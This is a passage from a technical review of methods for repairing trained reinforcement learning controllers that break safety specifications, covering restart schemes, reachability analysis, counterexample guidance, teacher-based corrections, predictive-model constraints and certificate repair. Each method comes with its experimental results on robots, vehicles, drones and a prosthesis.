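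This guarantee gives limited assurance to someone repairing a policy. It covers the return, so it implies fewer violations only to the extent that the reward penalises them. The return is also averaged over the mixed starts, so performance from ordinary starts can fall while the average rises. A lander that always starts high above the ground doesn't meet the assumption about uniform starts. Marzari and colleagues note that the theory behind the original bound doesn't hold for most practical deep learning algorithms.

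### Results on running, power networks and navigation

The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theory. Marzari and colleagues did 1,600 training runs, 50 for each combination of method and task. In two tasks, a simulated robot (a one-legged hopper or a two-legged "half-cheetah") had to run without exceeding a speed limit. In the third, the agent controlled generators in a small power network and had to keep the network within its operating limits. In the fourth, a wheeled robot had to reach targets without a map and avoid collisions.

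They added restarts to PPO and TRPO, with a small penalty for each violation. On the running tasks, the agents with restarts broke the speed limit much less often and earned lower returns, which is unsurprising because the reward grows with speed. The agents with restarts also violated the power network's limits less. On navigation, PPO with restarts collided less and earned higher returns. TRPO ended with about the same number of collisions either way, but with restarts it learned sooner to avoid them and earned a higher return.

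The researchers also tested Lagrangian versions, which adjust the weight of the penalty during training. The table gives the percentage of training steps on which the agents exceeded the permitted amount of violation.

| Task | PPO | PPO with restarts | TRPO | TRPO with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 57 | 4 | 51 | 25 |
| Half-cheetah | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Power network | 44 | 59 | 58 | 79 |
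| Navigation | 46 | 44 | 64 | 56 |

Restarts made training much safer on the running tasks but more dangerous on the power network, where the agent repeatedly started with an unstable grid. By the end of training, all the methods met their limits. Agents without restarts had higher returns on the running tasks, while agents with restarts performed better on the other two. The limits are loose, however. The navigation robot could be in collision on 20 of an episode's 500 steps and still meet its limit, which is a much weaker requirement than "never collide".

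For navigation, Marzari and colleagues also measured the remaining violations with a neural network verifier. They chose three retrain areas and defined which speeds would cause a collision in each. The verifier splits an area into smaller and smaller boxes and computes the range of actions that the network can output in each box. Adding up the boxes with dangerous actions gives the share of the area in which the policy would collide. In the third area, for example, this share was 0.59% for ordinary PPO and 0.22% with restarts. Across four algorithms and three areas, the policies with restarts had the lower share in 10 of 12 comparisons. The exceptions were TRPO in the third area, where the share was 1% with restarts and 0.8% without, and its Lagrangian version in the first, where both shares were below 0.001%.

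Measuring a share in this way is better than waiting for rare collisions in simulation, because it covers every state in the box. But the boxes came from training the agents that used restarts, which gives those agents an advantage in the comparison. The verifier also checks only a single decision, and it counts all states in a box equally, even those the robot seldom reaches. In a test on a real wheeled robot, the TRPO policy with restarts took a longer, safer path where the ordinary one drove straight into an obstacle, but this was a demonstration in a few difficult situations, without a measured collision rate.

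All these agents started from random weights and collected their retrain areas during the same training run, so the results don't show how well ε-retrain repairs a finished policy. An engineer using it for repair would need to change two things. A trained policy that rarely violates the specification would fill the list of retrain areas very slowly, so it would make sense to fill the list beforehand by searching for failures, for example with Bayesian optimisation. The initial ε of 1 would also be too high, because the policy would at first train almost entirely near failures and could lose its ordinary behaviour. Starting at 0.1, as in the calculation above, seems safer.

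### Computing the unsafe states of a trained policy

ε-retrain learns about a violation only after the agent has committed it. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, start with a trained policy and compute where it would choose an unsafe action. Their requirement has to be a rule about single decisions, under which the policy's action must lie in a permitted set for every state in a stated region.

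Such a computation can be exact for networks whose units output either zero or a linear function of their input. These networks divide the state space into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the output is a linear function of the state. Suppose a lander must apply a positive corrective thrust at every tilt between 6 and 20 degrees, and its network outputs 0.1 × tilt − 1 over that range. The output is zero or negative at tilts up to 10 degrees, so the unsafe states are those from 6 to 10. With more than one input, the unsafe states form polyhedra, which the program can describe by their corner points. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with network size, which limits the analysis to fairly small policies.

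Yang and colleagues started new training episodes from the corner points, with a 30-point penalty for violations. Their agent learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains on stored experience. The agent kept its old experience during the repair, so the updates still included ordinary flight, which offers some protection against forgetting. PPO can't protect against forgetting in this way because it discards each batch after use.

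On a simulated rocket lander, all 15 repairs succeeded within two to six epochs of retraining. Yang and colleagues describe the loss of performance as negligible. Fixing one safety property sometimes broke the other, so the analysis has to cover every property again after each round, including those that held before. (The paper's other benchmark, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks called ACAS Xu, tests the general repair method without this reinforcement learning step.)

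Of the restart methods here, this one is closest to the refinement problem because it starts with a trained agent, finds every violation in the stated region, and ends with a proof. The proof covers only the rule about single decisions, so a policy that obeys the rule everywhere could still land badly for another reason. Someone also has to know in advance which actions are acceptable in which states. Some of the computed states may never occur in flight. Training on them makes the proof possible, but it can change the policy without preventing any real failures.

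### Small simulations built from recorded runs

Both methods above need a simulator that can start in a chosen state. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) instead build small practice environments from the agent's recorded runs.

Their specification limits a probability, for example by requiring that the agent reach an unsafe state on at most 20% of runs. One failed run can't show that the agent breaks this limit, because the limit allows one run in five to fail. A counterexample is instead a small part of a model that is enough by itself to put the probability of reaching an unsafe state over the limit. Suppose one action leads onto a ledge 30% of the time, and the next action leads to a fall 80% of the time. The probability of a fall is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, so these two actions alone form a counterexample to the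 20% limit.

The method alternates between exploring the real environment and practising offline:

1. While the agent explores, a statistical test tracks how often it fails. Once the failure rate is very probably above the limit, and at least 50 samples are in, exploration stops.
2. The program draws boxes around the unsafe states seen so far. Every known unsafe state must lie in a box, but the boxes may also contain a small share of the safe ones, usually up to 5%.
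3. It merges neighbouring regions that behave alike and estimates the transition probabilities between regions from the recorded runs. This reduced one grid from 3,200 states to 30.
4. An optimiser finds the smallest part of this model that breaks the limit. The program then forbids some of the decisions in that part and searches again, which yields further counterexamples.
5. The agent practises inside each counterexample. The model determines which region comes next, and the program fills in a matching transition from the recorded runs. When the agent reaches an unsafe state, it receives a penalty, which lowers its value estimates for the actions that led there.

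A counterexample shows that some policy could break the limit within the model, but not necessarily the agent's current one. Ji and Filieri therefore steer the optimiser towards actions the agent is likely to choose. The statistical test also helps, because it is based on the agent's actual failures and does not intervene when the agent behaves well.

They tested the method in four small navigation environments, where the agent could move in four directions with some randomness. The comparison agents used Q-learning, which stores a value for each state and action, or its neural network version, DQN. The table gives the share of safe episodes during exploration, followed by the reward.

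| Environment | Standard agent | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 29.9% / 0.92 | 57.2% / 0.99 |
| Frozen lake | 33.9% / 0.55 | 44.3% / 0.59 |
| Continuous grid | 54.8% / 0.75 | 68.7% / 0.78 |
| Mars rover | 68.1% / 0.95 | 77.5% / 0.86 |

The paper's main result is an average relative improvement of 40.3% in safety over the standard agents. The average absolute gain is about 15 percentage points. Only the Mars rover lost reward. The optimiser's average time ranged from 0.08 to 3.9 seconds across environments, and each offline phase used between 6 and 21 counterexamples.

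These agents began with random value estimates, so the figures show only that initial training was safer. The method could also start from a trained agent, since Ji and Filieri allow earlier runs or an existing model as input, and the logs of a deployed policy would provide both. They also prove that learning eventually converges to a policy that satisfies the requirement and earns the highest possible reward, if one exists. The proof doesn't cover a common reason for repair, where the policy with the highest reward violates the requirement.

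### Choosing which failures to practise

If a policy fails in several places, the designer has to decide how to divide the restarts among them. Chen and Xie (2026) studied this problem in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, using a long card game in which a run takes several hundred decisions. They wanted the agent to win and had no formal specification, but they also had to decide where it should practice. In an early measurement, the last boss fight accounted for 7% of one agent's decisions and 59% of its losses.

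In their training, half of the episodes start from stored states, which fall into twelve situations such as "start of act two" or "boss fight in act three". Situations where the agent has recently lost more complete games get more restarts. When the agent loses a fight, 65% of the blame goes to that fight and 35% to the start of the act, because a badly assembled deck may have decided the fight before it began. Similarly, if a lander fails because it entered its final descent too fast, part of the blame belongs to the earlier phase of the flight.

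Chen and Xie use an example to show that the stage where an agent fails most often is not always the one where improvement helps most. Suppose an agent must pass two stages and succeeds at them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, so it completes 30% of runs. It fails at stage one on 40% of runs and at stage two on 30%, so most failures occur at stage one. Yet raising the success rate at stage one by 0.1 increases completion to 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, while the same improvement at stage two increases it to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

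They compared failure-driven restarts with restarts spread evenly over the twelve situations, in agents trained from random weights. For one game character, the agents trained with failure-driven restarts won more often from each of three initialisations, by 3.6 percentage points on average. For another, the effect was small and changed sign. Spreading restarts evenly over the known failures is therefore a reasonable default, and ε-retrain does the same with its retrain areas.

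Within a situation, Chen and Xie prefer to restart from states whose outcome is uncertain. They estimate the chance of losing from a state as q = (losses + 1) / (restarts + 2) and give the state a weight of 0.1 + 4q(1 − q). A state with four losses in eight restarts gets a weight of 1.1, and one with eight losses in eight gets 0.46. This rule would also be useful for repair because a state that always leads to failure may lie in the losing set, where practice can't help. ε-retrain has no such check and always restarts exactly one step before the violation. One step may be early enough for a slow robot to avoid a wall, but not for a fast car to avoid a cliff edge.

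### The costs of restarting

A simulator may be unable to start in the state the engineer wants. Setting the lander's position and velocity is easy, but many simulators also have variables that the agent can't see. The features of a retrain area vary independently, so a random point in it may combine sensor readings that no real arrangement of obstacles could produce. On physical hardware, someone has to put the machine into the dangerous state by hand.

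Chen and Xie avoid the problem by replaying the game from its beginning with the same random seed and the same actions until it reaches the stored state. In their final check, all 3,765 restarts reproduced the recorded observation. Replay takes simulator time and works only if the simulator is deterministic, but it produces only states the agent can reach. It also restores the history. A restart that sets only the robot's position loses the record of whether the robot has already visited A under "visit A, then B", and it loses the running deadlines under a timed STL requirement.

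Restarts also change what the agent optimises. With a share ε of failure starts, training maximises

(1 − ε) · (return from ordinary starts) + ε · (return from failure starts).

Suppose a change to the policy gains 5 points on episodes that start from failures and loses 1 point on ordinary ones. If 10% of training episodes start from failures (ε = 0.1), the average training score falls by 0.4, so training tends to reject the change. At ε = 0.5 the average rises by 2, so training tends to accept it, although the policy now does worse on nearly every run in normal use. The best action in a state doesn't depend on where the episode began, so this trade-off arises only because all states share the same network weights. As Chen and Xie point out, PPO's probability ratio corrects for changes in the policy but not for the changed starts. An engineer could recover the original objective by giving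 restart episodes less weight, but the rare failure would then count as little as before.

In a Lagrangian method, mixing failure starts with normal ones can also distort the constraint. If the algorithm measures violations on all its training episodes, the failure starts raise the measured rate above the rate in normal use. The multiplier then grows more than it should, which makes the constraint stricter than the engineer specified. This may partly explain why the agents with restarts complied so early on the running tasks and ended with lower returns.

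The last drawback is that the agent may get worse in situations it used to handle. Chen and Xie continued training three agents, which had already trained on about a billion decisions or more, for another 118 million decisions at the highest difficulty with failure-driven restarts. One character's win rate at that difficulty rose from 12.4% to 15.6% over 2,560 test games. The new policy won 269 games that the old one had lost, but it also lost 187 that the old one had won. Not all of those losses reflect a decline in skill, because one different choice early in a game can change the rest of it. At the easiest difficulty, the same character's wins fell from 479 to 460 out of 512. That drop could be chance (p = 0.027), since it was one of twelve such comparisons, but it is what one would expect from an agent that practises only the hardest cases. The earlier policies had also trained with restarts,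 so neither the gains nor the losses can be attributed to restarts alone.

An engineer who repairs a policy this way should therefore measure the satisfaction rate from ordinary starts only. The failure rate on restart episodes is useful for deciding when to stop training on a particular failure, but it is a poor estimate of how often the policy will fail in use.

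## Learning corrections from a safer controller or a model of the system

Restarts give an agent more practice near its failures, but it still has to find the right action by trial and error. Sometimes another source can supply that action, such as a slower controller that engineers trust, a search through a simulator, or a model that predicts what an action will lead to. Repair then becomes supervised learning, in which the policy learns to reproduce the supplied actions. Researchers often call this source the teacher.

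### A loss with two terms

Let F be a set of states where the old policy fails, and let a*(s) be the teacher's action in state s. Let K be a set of states where the old policy already acts correctly. A typical loss for the repair is

L(θ) = average over F of ‖π_θ(s) − a*(s)‖² + λ · average over K of ‖π_θ(s) − π_old(s)‖²,

where θ stands for the network's weights. The first term pulls the policy towards the teacher in failing states, and the second holds it to its old actions elsewhere.

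The weight λ matters most when the network can't tell the failing states from the others. In the extreme case, training can adjust only one number b, which adds the same extra thrust in every state. If the failing states need b = 1 and the others need b = 0, the loss is (b − 1)² + λb², which is smallest at b = 1/(1 + λ). This gives b = 0.5 for λ = 1 and b = 0.91 for λ = 0.1. If a lander needs at least 0.8 of extra thrust to comply, λ = 1 leaves the failing states in violation and also changes the thrust in every state that was fine before. A real network has thousands of parameters and can often satisfy both terms, so the conflict is limited to states that look similar but need different actions.

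Averaging each term over its own set also matters. If an engineer pools 10 failing states with 1,000 correct ones in a single average, the corrections make up only about 1% of the loss.

A low loss is not evidence that the repaired policy satisfies the specification, because squared error penalizes too much thrust and too little equally, while only one of them may violate the specification. Checking compliance still requires flying the policy through complete runs.

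Copying a teacher makes sense when the teacher itself is unsuitable for deployment because it is too slow, needs a simulator it can rewind, relies on sensors the product lacks, or performs well only in emergencies. No teacher can help in the losing set. The policy's inputs must also include whatever the teacher's decisions depend on. If the teacher swerves because it detects ice and the policy's inputs don't show the ice, the training data pairs the same input with two different actions, and minimizing squared error trains the policy to output an action in between.

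### Turning takeovers into training data

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) pairs a trained policy with a safety controller that can override it, like a shield. Before each action, a model of the system simulates the policy a fixed number of steps ahead. If the predicted run is safe, the policy acts. Otherwise, an optimiser looks for a safe sequence of actions that starts with the policy's choice. If it finds none, the safety controller takes over and applies the first action of a safe sequence that starts with a different action.

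This protection is slow. In a driving test, the policy took 0.0003 seconds to choose an action, while the safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average, thirteen times the interval between control actions. That delay is workable in a simulator but not in a real car. After a successful repair, the predicted runs are nearly always safe, so the optimiser rarely has to run.

The simplest version of the repair runs the policy and the safety controller together and records each state with the action actually applied. It trains the policy on all the records so far, then repeats both steps until the safety controller no longer intervenes or the round limit is reached. Where the safety controller did not intervene, the recorded action is the policy's own, so the data cover both terms of the loss. Repetition is important because the retrained policy visits new states, where the safety controller can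 supply further corrections.

A policy that copies a cautious teacher also becomes cautious. Suppose every step costs between 0 and 1, and the original policy is the best possible one for the task. If a share ε of runs of H steps contains a takeover, the takeovers raise the expected cost by at most εH, because runs without one don't change and a single takeover can affect every later step. With H = 400 and takeovers on 10% of runs, that is up to 40. A flawless copy of the safety controller's behaviour would have the same extra cost. (Zhou and colleagues derive a looser limit with a term in H² and conclude that the extra cost can grow quadratically. With at most 1 per step, it can't.)

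### Correcting whole runs instead of single actions

For example, a policy may let a car drift towards the edge of its lane. The safety controller intervenes only at the last moment, steers back hard and returns control to the policy, which drifts again. A policy that learns from these takeovers learns to zigzag. Steering slightly earlier would be enough, but the policy can't learn this from the takeovers, because the controller doesn't intervene in the earlier states, where the original action is still safe.

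Zhou and colleagues therefore look for the safe policy that stays closest to the original. They start with safe runs from a policy that has already had the simple repair, and measure its deviation from the original policy π₀ as

½ Σ ‖π(x_t) − π₀(x_t)‖², summed over all recorded states x_t.

Lowering this sum means changing the weights, but the safety requirement concerns the states, and its connection to the weights is indirect. The method gets around this by optimising small changes to the recorded runs themselves, δx_t to each state and δu_t to each action. These changes have to obey three relations:

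- δu_t ≈ (∂π/∂x) δx_t + (∂π/∂θ) δθ, which links a change of action to a change of weights δθ.
- δx_{t+1} ≈ (∂f/∂x) δx_t + (∂f/∂u) δu_t, where f is the model of the system. A different action now shifts every later state.
- φ(x_t + δx_t) ≤ 0, where φ is positive in unsafe states. For an STL requirement, φ can be the robustness with its sign flipped.

The optimiser finds the changes that bring the runs closest to the original policy's behaviour without making them unsafe. The policy then trains on the altered runs, and another pass of the simple repair removes any takeovers that have come back. The cycle ends when the deviation stops falling. The optimiser always has at least one permitted solution, because it starts with safe runs and can leave them unchanged.

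The first test used a policy trained with PPO to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. The car reached the top in 83.8 steps on average, but arrived faster than a new speed limit allowed. The simple repair met the limit and took 89.3 steps. The minimal-deviation repair took 84.9 steps, avoiding four fifths of the slowdown, and the safety controller never intervened during its runs.

In the second test, a simulated car had learned from recorded human driving to go round a roundabout at 8 metres per second. The researchers then added a frictionless patch. If the car skidded out of its lane, it had to return within five seconds, but the original policy failed to do this. The safety controller had only a rough model of the car's motion.

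| Controller, with the icy patch | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Simple repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimal-deviation repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

The simple repair copied the safety controller's heavy braking along with its steering. It also caused a regression when the researchers removed the ice. Its policy still steered inwards at the same place and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary, while the minimal-deviation policy stayed in its lane. The simple repair had apparently tied the correction to the location, since the policy's inputs are position, speed and heading, which don't indicate ice before a skid.

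These results come from one road with one icy patch. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the patch or measure a satisfaction rate over many conditions, so it is unclear whether the car learned to handle ice in general or only this skid.

### Searching for a safe way through

Many systems have no safety controller. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a search in the simulator as the teacher. Its main test environment is the video game Super Mario Bros., where losing a life counts as a safety violation.

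The search tries sequences of the actions "right" and "jump". Whenever Mario dies, it backs up and tries another branch, until one sequence completes the level. The states it backs up to are good test cases, because the search found both a way to die and a way to survive from each one. These states are therefore outside the losing set, at least when the game behaves predictably.

One successful run provides little variety, so a genetic algorithm produces more runs. It inserts, replaces, removes and appends actions, joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, and favours runs that earn high rewards or reach new states. Software testers call this kind of random alteration fuzzing. With 100 runs in each of 50 generations, the algorithm uses 5,000 episodes.

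To test an agent, the program replays the actions that lead to a dangerous state and then lets the agent take over for a limited number of steps. It replaces 1% of the agent's actions with random ones, so an agent that barely avoids danger also tends to fail. For each failed test, the program collects the parts of the successful runs that pass close to that state and uses them as demonstrations for the repair.

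The agent is a variant of DQN and picks the action with the highest estimated value. An extra loss term trains it to value the demonstrated action above every alternative by some margin. With a margin of 1, if the demonstrated action is jumping, with a value of 5, and running has a value of 5.5, the loss is 1.5. The loss reaches zero once the value of jumping is 1 above that of running.

The training data partly protects the old behaviour. Before the repair, the agent fills a memory with its own experience by playing. Updates at first use only this memory, and the share of demonstrations then rises gradually to half. The agent then trains for another 5,000 episodes in the game. Nothing ties its actions directly to the old ones, so the protection is weaker than an explicit second term in the loss would give.

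Tappler and colleagues compared two rounds of this repair with continuing the original training, using the same total number of episodes for each and counting those used for fuzzing. On level 3, continued training improved neither safety nor reward. The first repair brought test failures close to zero, but the agents now got stuck at a place that no test covered, so their reward stayed low. The second repair added demonstrations for that place, and the reward rose while failures stayed rare.

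On level 4, the original agent already earned high rewards. The first repair fixed most of the failed tests but broke others, and safety fell overall. An engineer who rechecked only the original failures would have missed this. The second repair covered both the old and new failures and fixed most of each. Afterwards, only one test still failed, in three of the five training runs.

The third environment was a grid of three rooms with lava. According to the paper's text, the failure rate over 5,000 tests fell from 16% to 0.62%, and the repaired agent also reached the goal in fewer steps. However, the scale on the paper's chart of these tests stops at 3%, so the 16% may be a misprint for 1.6%. In that case, the repair would have cut failures by a factor of 2.6 rather than 26.

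All the repairs of a level started from the same trained agent, with five runs each. The agents that continued ordinary training had no demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't separate the gain from choosing demonstrations near failures from the gain from having any demonstrations.

### Safe corrections that produce a worse controller

Even a perfect set of corrected runs can lead to a worse policy. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest example. Its controllers learned from recorded data rather than by reinforcement learning, but the repair problem is the same. When a run violates an STL requirement, AUTOREPAIR searches for a replacement for part of the control signal, such as earlier braking in cruise control. The search raises the run's robustness while keeping the replacement close to the original signal. AUTOREPAIR then simulates the run again and repeats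 the process until the whole run is safe.

This usually yields several possible corrections. Lyu and colleagues compared three ways to choose one: taking the correction with the smallest safety margin, taking the one that changes the signal least, and picking at random. They then retrained two controllers for each of three systems. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test runs that satisfied the specification.

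| Controller | Original | Smallest margin | Smallest change | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4 | 76.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 92.5 |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 |

Every controller improved with at least one of the three choices of correction, but in 6 of the 18 cases the retrained controller satisfied the requirement less often than before. In the worst case, the rate fell from 97.4% to 76.0%. Corrections with a small margin worked best for the second cruise controller, although they should be the most fragile, since a slight copying error can turn them into violations. For all six controllers, the choice that did best on the retraining runs also did best on the test runs. An engineer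 could therefore try all three and pick the best without using the test set, but would have to retrain the controller three times.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that the quality of the retraining may be the cause. Small copying errors probably contribute, because they add up over a run. Suppose a policy reproduces the teacher's action on 99.9% of steps, with independent errors. Over 400 steps, about the length of the roundabout drive, it makes at least one error on 33% of runs. Even a harmless error can put the system into a state that no training run contains. The policy then has no example to follow, so further errors become more likely. A corrected signal is also specific to one run. It has the braking at the right second for that run, but the controller has to learn to judge from the state alone when to brake.

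Zhou and colleagues' loop is partly protected against this because their safety controller also labels the states that the changed policy reaches. Fixed demonstrations don't offer this protection, so Tappler and colleagues compensate by letting the agent practise in the game after it has learned from the demonstrations.

### Constraints from a predictive model

A predictive model can guide a repair even if nobody knows the right action. If a differentiable model predicts that an action will put too much pressure on a foot, its gradient shows in which direction to change the action. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, build their method, SARP, on this idea. In their experiments, the loss amounts to

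‖π_θ(s) − π_old(s)‖² + Σ κ_c g_c + (μ/2) Σ g_c²,

where g_c is the amount by which the predicted outcome breaks constraint c, or zero if it complies. If the limit is 50 and the model predicts 54, then g = 4. The weights κ and μ start small and grow in each round until every sample in the training data satisfies the constraints. The first term covers all the samples, including the failing ones, so the policy changes its old action only as far as the constraints force it to. The repair runs on stored data and needs no new interaction with the robot.

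In the first test, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach rooms in a hospital without collisions. Its original policy imitated 60 runs that a person had steered with a joystick, and reached the goal on 68.7% of test runs. The robot wandered at random for three hours to collect data for the collision model. Majd and colleagues also applied two reinforcement learning methods to the same original policy. One, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), limits expected violations at each update. The other combines DDPG with a filter that corrects dangerous actions. The ranges in the table cover two reward functions.

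| Method | Goals reached (%) | Samples without collision (%) | Simulation time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 68.7 | 74.4 | 0.5 |
| SARP | 98.1 | 97.8 | 3.5 |
| CPO, short training | 74.4–75.0 | 97.2–99.3 | 3.5 |
| DDPG with filter, short training | 72.1–78.2 | 99.7–99.8 | 6.5 |
| CPO, long training | 92.6–96.8 | 99.4–99.7 | 18.5–25.5 |
| DDPG with filter, long training | 90.4–94.1 | 99.9 | 24.5–33.5 |

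The comparison is useful because all the methods repair the same partly compliant policy. SARP reached the most goals and needed far less simulation, but it left 2.2% of samples in collision, compared with at most 0.6% for the two reinforcement learning methods after long training. Someone who cares mainly about the specification might accept the extra hours of training. All these figures count single samples, so they don't show how many runs were free of collisions from start to finish.

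The paper's description of the collision model is also incomplete, because it lists only the robot's distance readings as inputs and not the action. Boetius and Leue's safety critic had the same problem. The implementation must link the prediction to the action in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

Less accurate collision models hurt task performance more than safety. More than 94% of samples remained free of collisions, but the robot reached fewer than 90% of its goals once the model's accuracy dropped below 96%. This is probably because the models' false alarms trained the robot to be too cautious.

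The second test used a powered ankle prosthesis, where trial and error could hurt the wearer. The policy had learned from recordings of a healthy person's walk, and a second network predicted limb movements and heel pressure. Majd and colleagues repaired the policy to keep the pressure below 50 newtons per square centimetre and, separately, to limit how fast the ankle angle changes. The repair corrected at least 99% of the unsafe samples in stored test data. When one person walked with the device, the measurements stayed within both limits. The pressure limit held even for a policy that received no pressure readings, because the predictive network had supplied that information during the repair.

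On samples that had been safe before, the repair raised the error in the predicted ankle angles by 2% with pressure readings and by 30% without them. One wearer is too few to tell whether such changes are noticeable or harmful, and Majd and colleagues call for tests with more people.

### Repairing a controller together with its certificate

Some controllers come with a certificate, a function whose properties prove that the controller is safe. For safety requirements, this is often a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state. B must be at least zero in all starting states and negative in all unsafe ones. Wherever B is not negative, its rate of change plus B must be at least zero, so B can fall at a rate of at most 2 per second when B = 2, and at most 0.1 per second when B = 0.1. This maximum rate approaches zero as B does, so a run that starts with B ≥ 0 can never reach an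 unsafe state.

If both the controller and the certificate are neural networks, either can be wrong. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) presents a method that checks both for faults by watching the system run, without needing equations for the system or a backup controller.

A monitor that reports only collisions misses the earlier states in which the collision became unavoidable. Yu and colleagues also check the certificate's conditions. Suppose B is 0.5 now and 0.44 a tenth of a second later. It is falling at 0.6 per second, faster than the permitted rate of 0.5, so the monitor flags the state even though no collision has occurred. A second, predictive monitor estimates how soon the system could become unsafe or break one of the conditions, and flags the state if that time is too short.

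The flagged states then become training data for both networks. The loss penalises a negative B in starting states, a positive B in unsafe states, and a B that falls too fast. In the example, the last penalty is 0.1. Training can remove it by changing the controller's action to one that leads to a state with B of at least 0.45, or by changing the numbers the certificate assigns. The certificate thus replaces the teacher as the source of corrections, although it is also still learning. The loss has no term that keeps the controller close to its old actions.

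In the main test, a simulated delivery drone flew among 1,024 others. Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 runs and then evaluated the repaired networks on 50 more.

| Training data from | Flagged states | Time without collision (%) | Time with B ≥ 0 (%) | Time with a permitted rate of change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99 | 87.03 | 45.38 |
| Collisions only | 878 | 96.61 | – | – |
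| Certificate monitor | 548 | 99.13 | 100 | 90.66 |
| Predictive monitor, best of three settings | 1,000 | 99.09 | 100 | 91.67 |

The certificate monitor collected fewer states than the collision monitor but still produced a safer drone, so early warnings seem to be more useful than additional examples of collisions. However, the safety figures are shares of time, not of runs. Being in collision 0.87% of the time means an average of about one second per two-minute run. If every run included a second of collision, the satisfaction rate would be zero, but if the collision time came from long collisions in a few runs, the rate could be close to 99%.

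The repaired certificate doesn't prove anything yet, because its rate condition still fails about 8% of the time. Even a certificate with no observed faults would only have been tested on the states the monitor saw. In a second environment, a ship on a busy river was already safe almost all the time, but its certificate was poor. Yu and colleagues retrained only the certificate, which then broke its conditions much less often. This makes sense when a policy behaves well and only the proof is missing, because leaving the policy unchanged can't make its behavior worse.

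Yu and colleagues recommend their method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time, because joint training of a controller and a certificate depends on a good starting point. They acknowledge that a repaired controller could be worse than the original. They never saw this happen, but they repaired only the drone's controller.

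## Limiting how far retraining moves the policy

A rise in the satisfaction rate can hide regressions, and how much they matter depends on how the owner uses the policy. Suppose a lander's starting conditions fall into 100 equally likely regions, and the old policy satisfies its specification from 80 of them. After retraining, it succeeds from 85. Comparing the two policies region by region gives these counts:

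| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy succeeded | 70 | 10 |
| Old policy failed | 15 | 5 |

Here retraining fixed 15 regions and broke 10. Another retraining run might reach the same 85% by fixing five regions and breaking none. The difference matters to an operator who already avoids the 20 bad regions, because breaking 10 of the other 80 lowers that operator's success rate from 100% to 87.5%.

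If the 100 cases are random test runs instead of a complete list of regions, even the overall improvement is uncertain. Only the 25 runs on which the policies differ are evidence of which is better. If fixes and regressions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 10 would occur 42% of the time. An evaluator should therefore publish all four counts, not just the two rates.

### Weights, actions, states and verdicts

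One way to avoid regressions is to keep the new policy close to the old one. Closeness can be measured by the policies' weights, their actions, the states they visit or the verdicts they receive on the specification, and two policies that are close by one measure can be far apart by another.

The distance between the old and new weights is easy to compute, but it is a poor measure of how much the policy's actions have changed. If two hidden units swap places, along with all their connections, many weights change but every action stays the same. Conversely, if a network fires an engine whenever a score is positive, a tiny change in one weight can move the score from 0.001 to −0.001 and switch the engine off.

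A retrained policy that takes similar actions can still reach different states, because small differences can grow over a run. If a deviation grows by 5% per step, a difference of 0.01 becomes 1.3 after 100 steps. Even a small shift in states can change whether the run satisfies the specification, unless the old run's robustness exceeds that shift.

The table above compares verdicts on the specification, but policies with identical verdicts can still behave very differently. For example, a repaired lander might succeed from every region where the old one did but burn twice the fuel. An owner who cares about fuel also needs a limit on how much the actions or return change.

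### ISAR: protecting regions that already have a proof

In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) seek a policy that fixes as many failing regions as possible without losing the proof for any region that has one. The old policy keeps every existing proof, so the worst possible outcome is no improvement. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry had already studied how to repair one failing state while keeping a separate set of states safe, although Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues present preservation as a gap in earlier work. The earlier method requires a network with a special lattice structure.

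The algorithm of Lu and colleagues, incremental simulated annealing repair (ISAR), first divides the starting set into small boxes. It runs a verifier on each box and simulates 100 random starting states from it. This produces three groups:

- Verified regions, where the verifier proves that every starting state leads to success.
- Failing regions, where at least one of the 100 runs violates the specification.
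- Unresolved regions, where no run fails but the verifier finds no proof.

ISAR protects the verified regions and tries to repair the failing ones, but does neither for the unresolved regions. A region with 100 successful runs could still have a failure rate of up to 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

The algorithm then picks the failing region with the highest average robustness, since it should be the easiest to fix. It looks for weights θ that increase

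E(θ) = average of ρ over the region's failing samples + λ · average of ln ρ over all protected samples,

where ρ is the robustness of the run from each sample. The second term is a logarithmic barrier. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so reducing a protected run's margin from 2 to 1 costs 0.7, while reducing it from 0.02 to 0.01 costs the same. For negative robustness the logarithm doesn't exist, and the program uses a large negative number such as −1,000.

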